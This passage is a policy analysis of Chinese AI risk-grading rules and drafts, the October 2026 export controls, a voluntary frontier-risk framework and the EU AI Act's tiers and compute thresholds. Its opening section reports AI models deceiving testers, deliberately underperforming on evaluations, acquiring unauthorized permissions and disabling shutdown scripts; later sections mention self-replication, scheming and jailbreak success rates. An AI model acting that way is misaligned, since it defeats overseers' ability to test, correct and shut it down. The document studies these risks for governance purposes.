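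The most concrete passage is in the list of inherent risks, where TC260 says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, acquire permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around security measures. It may also deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that detected they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse. It concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests less reliable.

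TC260 also describes autonomous cyberattacks, in which an agent with a legitimate goal decides on its own to attack another system. It writes that in severe cases this could cause large-scale security incidents without warning.

None of these passages assigns a grade. The grading principle covers all AI risks, so an assessor could in theory grade loss of control, but the principle contains no special rule for it. The passages also don't give a test score at which a developer should stop training or tell the regulator.

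The risk is also hard to fit into one category. Deceiving evaluators is an inherent risk, an attack that an agent starts by itself is an application risk, and AI escaping human control is a derivative risk, but a single failure could involve all three. A developer that assessed each one separately might grade them all as moderate and never grade the disaster they could cause together.

### The intelligence criterion and the top level

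Only one of the Framework's three grading criteria, the level of intelligence, concerns what a model can do. The other two, scenario and scale, cannot be assessed without an application, or at least a plan for one. An assessor of an unreleased model therefore has only one criterion to use and no rule for reaching a grade from it alone.

If an assessor measures intelligence by test results, a model that deliberately performs badly will get too low a grade. The assessor would need other evidence, such as signs that the model recognized it was being tested, or results from a version retrained to do its best. TC260 recognizes that deception weakens safety tests, but the grading principle doesn't account for it.

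TC260's draft standard grades risk by probability as well as severity. A catastrophic risk could reach the top level, but a very unlikely one can rank below a minor harm that is common.

In a 58-page report from November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) ranked risks for government attention by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, CAICT gave medium priority to data leaks by chatbots in certain industries, which are likely but less severe. It gave medium-low priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence because this was unlikely in the near term, though the harm would be very severe. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

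A ranking like this can be reasonable for deciding what to work on first, but it is less suitable for deciding which models need safeguards. A risk with a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1 million people would cause 100 deaths a year on average, more than a fault that is certain to kill ten. An assessor who marks that risk down for being improbable could still grade it below the fault. Estimates of likelihood can also go out of date quickly. Ten months after CAICT published its ranking, TC260 was describing models that had broken out of their test environments.

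### Foundation models in the scholars' drafts

Article 50 of the draft led by Zhang Linghan would classify some foundation models as "critical AI" based on their computing power, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scale of use. Developers adapt foundation models to many tasks, and a model could enter this tier whichever tasks it was used for. Its developer would know its computing power and number of parameters before release.

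The scale-of-use measure makes it unclear whether the tier covers a model before its release. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and keeps it in-house until September, so that it has no outside users for six months. If regulators require a model to be large on all three measures, this one stays out of the tier until September. If they weigh the measures together, it could enter in March. The article gives no figures that would settle which reading applies.

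The draft's reliance on regulators to find critical systems is also a bigger weakness here, because a model on a private server is much harder to spot than a popular chatbot.

The Model AI Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would apply earlier, because it requires permits before development. Its negative list would cover frontier capability if the proposed AI office listed every model above a certain level of ability, but not if the office listed only particular products, such as diagnostic software.

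Articles 25 and 26 of the Nanjing University draft classify AI by use, so neither covers a model that has no use yet. A clause on systemic risk could cover such a model if the model's abilities triggered the clause. But "systemic risk" can also mean harm from a mediocre system that millions of people depend on, and a clause based on that meaning would be another measure of scale.

The Zhejiang University draft examines ability in the most detail, but its ability grades are meaningful only in relation to a task. This works well for an employer choosing software, who decides the task, but badly against theft or misuse, because the attacker then decides it.

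Instead of a tier, Zhou Hui, a scholar at the academy's law institute who worked on the Model AI Law, has proposed giving the State Council emergency power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that Zhou cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and insists on strict conditions to keep officials from abusing the power. The State Council would still need a way to learn which models met those conditions, such as a reporting duty for the most capable models.

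### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies could not export a prohibited technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), invited comments until 15 November.

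The draft sorts some AI technology directly by what it can do. The magazine 南风窗 sets out the main thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026):

| Technology | Condition | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models that provide services | Training on China's core data | Prohibited |
| Large models that provide services | Training on China's important data | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models | At least 10^26 operations of computing, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability | Restricted |
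| Agents | High performance in planning, teamwork or the use of tools | Restricted |
| Agents | High performance, and mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |

A large model qualifies if it meets any one of the three technical conditions. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is below the size threshold, but it qualifies because it ranks in the top ten.

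The thresholds for agents come closer to measuring capability itself, and they grade it numerically, which the Framework does not. An agent qualifies on planning if it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 per cent accuracy in dividing up the work and 90 per cent success on the subtasks. It qualifies on teamwork if it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once within set limits for time and consistency. It qualifies on tool use if it can handle at least 200 third-party tools, choose the right one 90 per cent of the time, and succeed 90 per cent of the time when combining three or more.

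The ministries would also prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could endanger national security and humanity's common security if non-state groups or hostile organizations obtained it. The spokesperson also described the easier procedures for some exports as an example of managing technology by grade and type.

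A model can therefore enter a restricted tier because of its ability, before deployment and regardless of its purpose, apart from the conditions on training data and sensitive uses. The tier passes the test as a way of sorting models, but its consequences are much narrower than those of a safety regime. A developer could deploy a model above all three thresholds across China without an export licence. It could also let foreign customers use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the ministry does not count these as exports of the model's technology.

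The limits are clearest in the treatment of open models. The export draft exempts models already in the public domain, and future open releases qualify for automatic licences, as 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports. Anyone can download an open model and try to remove its safeguards. TC260 lists this as a risk in the Framework and adds that developers cannot update or repair every copy. The export draft examines an open release less closely than a private licence to a foreign bank, whereas a system for preventing catastrophic misuse would do the opposite.

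The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for protecting a technological lead, but a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when better models appear. The top-ten threshold has the same weakness, since a model can drop out of the ranking without losing abilities.

Chinese and foreign accounts of the purpose differ in emphasis. The spokesperson cited safety, including the risks of losing control of AI and of the technology spreading improperly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as a way to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and competition with Washington. 南风窗 traces it partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta, which China's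 planning agency blocked in April 2026. In *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), the state media commentary account Yuyuan Tantian lists the priorities as data security, sensitive uses and computing infrastructure, and stresses that the rules manage exports, not the technology itself.

In talks that began in June 2026, officials considered options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The October proposal is closer to light registration.

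One part is already binding. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered and gone on to release models openly and license them overseas. For now, the tier gives the commerce ministry a record of who is exporting what, but does not require anyone to test whether a model is dangerous.

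### Red and yellow lines outside the regulators

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI designed their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for that kind of test. They published it in July 2025 as a voluntary guide for developers. It covers seven areas of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical weapons;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that AI systems carry out without human control;
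- strategic deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

The analysis covers the environment in which a model operates, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. For example, the ability could be correcting mistakes in a laboratory procedure for growing a virus. The threat might come from a person who wants to cause an outbreak but lacks training. The environment might be an open release, which anyone can modify, or a secure service for approved scientists, where the same ability poses less risk.

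Evaluators then compare the model with two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk the framework treats as intolerable. If the model is below the yellow line, in the green zone, the developer can deploy it as usual and keep monitoring it. If it is between the two lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control of deployment. If it is beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

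Unlike the top level of the scale in TC260's Framework, a red line does not allow a developer to offset the danger by showing that the model is useful or that disaster is unlikely. A red line also comes with an instruction, whereas the Framework's top level has no fixed consequence.

When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, it found that none had crossed a red line. All of them stayed in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, entered the yellow zone for self-replication or for deception and scheming. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The evaluators could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

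Results of this kind can be out of date within a year, which would mislead a developer that relied on them. In late 2025 the laboratory and two other Chinese institutions published PACEbench, a set of cyberattack tests with several computers, uncertain targets and working defences. The seven models they tested solved some simple tasks, but none got past real defences such as a web application firewall, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. By September 2026 TC260 was writing about models that had entered real outside systems during tests.

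Concordia AI tries to keep up by testing models repeatedly on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The following month, its *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

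The size of a rise in an index depends on how the evaluators build their scale, so a severalfold rise does not mean that a catastrophe is severalfold more likely. It is easier to interpret whether a model has crossed a threshold, if the evaluators set that threshold in advance. Neither result creates a legal duty, so a developer whose model crosses the threshold can strengthen its safeguards, delay its release or carry on.

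Government institutes can also grade models by dangerous ability. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Non-experts asking in ordinary language obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could cause real harm unchanged. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced methods to bypass their safeguards. These results concern misuse and would be the same for a given model whether a hospital or a bank used it. They would be a good basis for a frontier tier, but CAICT's grades carry no duties.

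### Whether official grading is moving towards frontier risk

There is good evidence that Chinese officials are taking extreme risks more seriously. In November 2025 the government's white paper on arms control described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as increasingly prominent. The same month an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, called for international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting model deployment. In September 2026 China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and AI's role in biological risk, according to Concordia AI.

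Texts without legal force can also lead to binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that version 2.0 of the Framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. If so, the passages on deception and self-improvement in version 3.0 may later become testing requirements. Open models could be an early subject of such rules. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may introduce graded management to balance their security risks against their benefits.

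The other reading is that official grading still concerns applications, content and social stability, while frontier risk is discussed only by experts and in speeches. The duties already in force support this reading, since they depend mainly on a service's influence over public opinion or its number of users. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. AI Safety in China points out that TC260's guide to grading AI incidents does not explicitly address frontier risks.

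Political attention is also uneven. Official summaries of the main sessions at the 2025 World Internet Conference barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety, despite the expert committee's report. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Officials who hold that view have less reason to create a special tier for frontier models, since they can expect ordinary product supervision to handle most problems.

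The second reading describes the present system better. Concern about frontier risk has grown faster than efforts to grade it, and the only official scheme that grades models by capability does not restrict companies' use of them within China. But the export draft weakens a common excuse for this gap, that capability is too vague to regulate. Two ministries have proposed figures for computing power, size, planning and tool use, and companies are already deciding whether their models meet them.

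Regulators could use those figures to decide which developers must test a model for dangerous abilities before using it, even internally, and report the results to the CAC. They would have to stop using the top-ten ranking to decide when a model leaves the tier, because a dangerous model could otherwise escape supervision once newer models overtook it. They would also need a separate route for smaller models found to have dangerous abilities, such as writing attack code. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have already outlined most of what the tests should cover.

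## How the Chinese tiers compare with the EU AI Act's tiers for uses of AI

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI into four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. A separate tier covers general-purpose models.

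The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties mainly on systems that help decide what happens to individuals or that keep products safe, while China places its heaviest duties mainly on services that can influence public opinion or form emotional ties with users. The same product can therefore rank near the top under one set of rules and near the bottom under the other.

### The four tiers

The EU AI Act's top tier now contains ten prohibited practices. They include manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scoring people on their social behaviour, scraping photographs from the internet to build face-recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons.

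Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to the second tier, high-risk systems. The third tier sets disclosure duties. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, deepfakes need a label, and generated content must carry marks that software can detect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A system can belong to both tiers. For example, a chatbot that gives medical triage advice must both disclose that it is AI and meet the high-risk duties.

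The fourth tier covers all other uses of AI, such as spam filtering, and carries almost no duties of its own. Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes. The first, set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Medical devices are the usual example. A feature added for convenience counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health or safety.

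The second route is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, including credit and insurance;
- law enforcement;
- migration;
- justice and democratic processes.

Whether a system is on this list depends on its intended purpose. A language model that summarizes reports is not high-risk, but the same model becomes high-risk when a company sells it for ranking job applicants.

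Annex III has an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider can use it if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or only prepares for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Under the text of Article 6 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider judges for itself whether it qualifies, but must document its reasoning before the product goes on sale and register the system. Chinese companies that grade their own applications have the same incentive to choose the lower tier. Unlike them, an EU provider that opts out of the high-risk tier leaves a record that regulators can find.

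According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, a provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, run a quality management system, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and achieve adequate accuracy. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. The provider performs this check itself for most uses in Annex III. The exception is biometric systems, which may need an independent body to perform it.

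### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were not ready on time, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

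| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks for generative systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
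| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026 the EU's high-risk duties have thus not yet taken effect, whereas China's filing and assessment rules already bind companies. Developers have a reason to launch before the EU duties start, because a system lawfully on the market by then can stay there without meeting them, provided that its design does not change significantly and it is not intended for public authorities.

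The EU AI Act's newest bans cover apps that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them if it offers a system made for this purpose. It also breaks them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with another system, such as a general image generator, and the provider has no reasonable safeguards, such as good filters. Someone who uses AI at work or in business breaks the bans only by using a system to make such material.

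This ban resembles China's method more than the rest of the Act does. The EU wrote it after seeing a particular kind of product cause harm, much as the CAC banned virtual partners for minors.

### Five points of comparison

The table compares the EU's high-risk tier with the upper tiers in China's binding rules on algorithms, generative AI and AI companions.

| | EU high-risk tier | China's binding upper tiers |
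|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the tier | Legislators list the uses; the provider checks its product against the list | Regulators set the conditions; the provider checks first, and for companions the CAC can order an assessment |
| Whose harm counts | Individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights | National security and public order, as well as individuals' rights |
| Is the list in the statute? | Yes, in Annex III | No, the conditions are in departmental rules |
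| Main duty | Build and document a compliant system before sale | Assess security and file the algorithm or send in a report |
| Highest fine under the rules themselves | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 100,000 yuan for algorithms; 200,000 yuan for companions |

The second row needs the most qualification. Sajduk and Dziwisz (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of AI Development Strategies*, contrast an EU law centred on human rights with a Chinese framework heavily influenced by national security concerns. This is fair for the upper tiers, but Chinese rules also protect individuals. The algorithm rules forbid companies from using a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices, as the law firm Han Kun notes in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). The companion rules forbid content that damages a user's dignity or mental health. However, harm to individuals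 seldom determines whether a service has to file in China.

The EU AI Act omits some risks that the Chinese tiers cover. It excludes systems used exclusively for national security, and it does not treat a threat to social stability as a ground for calling a system high-risk.

The difference in the third row affects how quickly each side can act. China published its draft rules on AI companions on 27 December 2025, and the final version took effect less than seven months later. The EU's high-risk duties will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The Commission can change the uses in Annex III without a new law, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have at least three months to object. China's faster process gives companies less warning and less certainty. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei of Han Kun also pointed out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*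 (2026) that regulators have to base each new rule on other statutes because China has no national AI law.

Regulators also receive different information under the two systems. An EU provider keeps most of its technical file and hands it over on request. A Chinese provider of AI companions sends its assessment to the provincial CAC office, which reviews the reports in writing every year and can inspect the provider's premises. Under Article 29, in City-Yuwa's translation, officials who find a fairly large risk can summon the company's legal representative for a talk.

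Under the EU AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million for breaching its high-risk duties and up to €70 million for a prohibited practice. For smaller EU companies, the lower of the Act's two limits applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000 for a high-risk breach. China's maximum fine for failing to file an algorithm is about US$15,000.

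Fines in China can be much higher if the company has also mishandled personal data. China Briefing reports that the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

### Three products under both systems

A hiring tool, a companion chatbot and a news recommender show how these differences work out:

| Product | EU AI Act | China's binding AI rules |
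|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool that scores applicants | High-risk from December 2027 | Usually no upper tier |
| Companion chatbot | Transparency duties; high-risk if it reads emotions from the voice | Assessment at launch and again as the service grows |
| News recommender | No specific tier; separate platform law for the largest services | Security assessment and filing at any size |

### A hiring tool

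Software that reads CVs and scores each applicant falls under employment, one of the areas in Annex III, and its provider cannot use the exemption because the software profiles people. From December 2027, a new product of this kind needs all the high-risk safeguards, including a person who can oversee the results and overrule them.

The provider would also have to look for bias. To check whether the software rejects disabled applicants more often, it may need data on their health, which EU law normally restricts. The Digital Omnibus allows the provider to process such data when other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. The provider must keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

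A simpler tool, such as software that only converts CVs into a standard format, might avoid the high-risk tier because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not evaluate applicants. Its provider would document that reasoning and register the tool.

In China, an employer that uses scoring software internally falls outside the generative AI measures because it does not offer the software to the public. Article 4 of those measures forbids discrimination by sex, age, health and several other characteristics in training data and algorithm design, but only for services the measures cover. A public recruitment website that ranks candidates would probably have to meet the basic duties in the algorithm rules. It would need a security assessment and a filing only if it could influence public opinion, and it is hard to argue that a ranked list of accountants could do that.

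Under the Personal Information Protection Law, applicants can still ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse one that software made alone. These rights give a rejected applicant a way to complain, but the EU tier also requires the provider to find faults before selling the tool.

The outcomes differ because the Chinese and EU tiers depend on harm to different parties. An unfair job rejection harms one person at a time and does not threaten public order, so it falls outside the main Chinese trigger. The Zhejiang University draft would change this by presuming that employment tasks have a high impact.

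### A companion chatbot

Annex III of the EU AI Act has no entry for AI companions. A provider must tell users that they are talking to AI and may not manipulate them or exploit their age or disability in ways that cause significant harm. The provider of a text-based companion has few other duties under the Act, no matter how many hours a day people use it.

The EU AI Act lists emotion recognition from biometric data, such as a person's voice, among the biometric uses in Annex III. If the Chengdu start-up in the earlier example sold its new model in Europe, its ability to detect sadness in a user's voice could move the whole product into the high-risk tier from December 2027. The upgrade could also have regulatory consequences in China, where it may count as a major change in the service.

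Before that upgrade, the Chinese rules are much stricter. They require assessments and also regulate the user's relationship with the AI. Providers may not aim to replace users' social contacts or control their psychology. They also may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Users can copy or delete their chat history, and providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in users' conversations, as Latham & Watkins explain.

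The EU's list does not suit the harms of AI companions. Most of its entries concern an institution with power over someone, such as an employer, a school or a border agency. A companion makes no official decisions about its user, who can leave at any time, at least in theory. China's regulators began with the product and considered what could go wrong with it. Jia and Long mention media reports of extreme incidents involving such services as one reason for the government's haste.

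The EU's general ban on manipulation could still apply to some of the worst companion apps, and its fines would be far higher than China's. But an EU regulator would have to prove that the app's technique distorted the user's behaviour and caused significant harm, or was likely to, while a Chinese official only has to check whether the provider displayed a reminder after two hours.

### A news recommender

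In China, a news app that chooses stories for each reader clearly meets the public-opinion condition, so it needs a security assessment and a filing even if it has only a few thousand readers.

The EU Act has no tier for this product. The Act's area of democratic processes covers systems intended to influence how people vote, but a news app's stated purpose is to find stories that its readers want. The provider may have to disclose AI-generated content under the Act's transparency rules, and has few other duties.

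The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online services, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create for society, reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. Under the Digital Omnibus, these assessments and audits are also the first step in examining AI that is part of such a platform, although the Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

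The EU also regulates recommenders' influence on society, but in a law other than the AI Act and only for the largest platforms, defined by their number of users. The usual description of the two systems is therefore incomplete for recommenders. A Chinese app with 5,000 readers has to file its algorithm, while a European app with 5 million readers has no comparable duty under either EU law.

This is partly because the two sides fear different things. EU legislators treat a small publisher's choice of stories mainly as a matter of free expression and worry about platforms that can affect a whole society. If a service could spread political content or organize people, Chinese regulators want to know about it before it becomes large. A filing duty that starts at launch suits that aim because a recommender can grow from thousands of users to millions within months.

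### Whether China copied the EU

The Chinese and EU systems look similar on paper, with duties that rise from one tier to the next. The dates rule out the EU AI Act as the origin of the Chinese method, though China is often said to have adopted the EU's risk-based approach.

China's Cybersecurity Law introduced the category of "important data" in 2017, four years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Data Security Law, with its two tests for grading data, passed in June 2021, two months after the proposal. China's algorithm rules took effect in March 2022. EU member states agreed on their common position on the Act on 6 December 2022, according to *欧盟 AI 法案立法观察* (2023), a history of the bill by Li Sheng and Gao Chaoxing of Han Kun. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, months after China's measures on generative AI took effect.

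The wording of the binding rules also points to a Chinese source. The generative AI measures and the companion rules both call for supervision by "category and grade", a phrase from Chinese data law. None of the binding rules has a general tier called "high-risk". The public-opinion condition in the algorithm and generative AI rules has no counterpart in Annex III of the EU Act.

Evidence of borrowing from the EU Act is stronger in later Chinese texts without legal force. The Nanjing University draft of April 2026 divides AI into prohibited uses and high-risk activities, the names of the EU's top two tiers. TC260's draft standard of July 2026 grades risk by probability and severity, the same two factors that define risk in Article 3 of the EU Act. This second similarity is weak evidence, because engineers assessed the safety of machines and chemical plants this way long before either text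 existed. The similarity between the Nanjing draft's structure and the EU's is less likely to be a coincidence.

Several Chinese scholars have recommended learning from Europe. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024), propose a law with general rules for all AI and special rules for particular fields, with its strictness adjusted to each setting. They warn that defining security too broadly would hold back industry. Wang Kaile, Chen Yunwei and Xiong Yonglan, in *人工智能监管政策与措施的国际比较及启示* (2024), rank the EU, the United States and Britain among the leaders in AI regulation and draw lessons for China. In their critique of the companion rules, Dong and Wang also use foreign experience to support their proposals, including a risk test before a service launches.

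These articles show that European ideas influence the Chinese debate. They are also evidence against the claim that China had already copied the EU, because scholars were still trying to persuade legislators to learn from it in 2024.

### Convergence or a different logic

Some observers see the two systems converging. China Briefing writes that graded duties under TC260's draft standard would follow similar logic to the EU Act. It expects that multinationals could reuse some of their European risk registers, impact assessments and monitoring systems in China. But it warns them not to assume the two are equivalent, because the Chinese draft also covers harm to people's thinking and China has its own rules on content.

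Other commentators emphasize the difference in structure. A VU Amsterdam blog contrasts the EU's single overarching standard with a Chinese approach in which several authorities regulate AI in different contexts. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, compares the EU's four fixed categories with the Framework's three grading criteria. It calls the EU system "technology-centric" and the Chinese one "dynamic". "Technology-centric" is misleading for the EU tiers described here, which depend on a system's purpose. "Dynamic" describes the Framework's ambitions, but the filing duty in force has a single trigger and does not change with a system's intelligence.

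The Carnegie Endowment (2023) made the structural argument more carefully. It described the EU as leaning towards a horizontal approach, with one law for many uses, and China as leaning towards a vertical one, with separate rules for different applications, but said neither approach was purely one or the other.

China now has a general framework and a draft grading standard for AI applications of every kind, although neither binds companies. The EU has moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the law for the machinery sector. It will also let other product laws replace some of the Act's requirements where those laws protect people equally well. The EU's changes bring it closer to China's practice of leaving details to each sector.

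The evidence for convergence is therefore much stronger in how the two sides organize their rules than in what puts a product in an upper tier. A Chinese regulator could adopt TC260's five levels and still require a small news app to file its algorithm while leaving an employer's hiring software alone. The two systems would converge in substance if China attached binding duties to the use of AI in decisions about jobs, credit and schooling, or if the EU added AI companions and recommender systems to Annex III.

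## Compute thresholds and why the Chinese texts set no number

The EU AI Act also has a tier for general-purpose models that applies regardless of how people use them. The main test is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the United States has used a threshold of 10^26.

One official Chinese text, the draft export controls, sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The texts on AI safety give no number. The Framework's grading principle does not mention compute, the generative AI measures define no grades, and Article 50 of the Zhang draft makes computing power a criterion without giving a figure. Foreign accounts can miss this omission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists a draft Chinese AI law with the EU AI Act and a US executive order as examples of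 rules that use compute. All three do use it as a criterion, but only the Chinese draft lacks a figure.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each prediction takes about two operations for every parameter involved, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

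training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

The word "active" matters because many leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3, released by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 896 experts and selects 16 for each token. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which only 104 billion are active, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

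DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the company's 2026 flagship. The same formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, nearly three times as many.

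The formula is approximate. It leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, and it covers only the main training run unless someone adds the later stages of training.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example of each method from the European Commission's guidelines. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 operations and matches the formula. Another took 370,000 hours of chip time, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. This implies that each chip performed about 490 trillion operations a second.

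An inspector with both sets of records could check one estimate against the other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses such comparisons as a way to verify what developers declare.

### The EU's thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25

The lower EU figure helps decide what counts as a general-purpose model. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model with about 1 billion parameters and a large dataset typically reaches that level. The figure is only a guide, since a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be versatile enough. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's working paper had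 used 10^22 as an example, so the figure rose tenfold within months.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of these duties.

Above 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act presumes that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models and so may pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. It then has four further duties:

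- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

An open-source licence does not remove any of them.

The provider can contest the presumption in its notification, for example by arguing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. That would be easy for an old model such as Zhipu AI's GLM-4, from January 2024, which probably passed 10^25 operations but is far behind the leading models of 2026. The extra duties end if the Commission accepts the argument. Otherwise they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so a provider gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

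The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Capability alone may not be enough for designation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the EU AI Act as also requiring that a model pose systemic risk, which the Act defines separately.

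A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that would be about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, nearly as much as DeepSeek needed to train V3 from scratch. Hardly any company that adapts a model for its own customers will use nearly that much.

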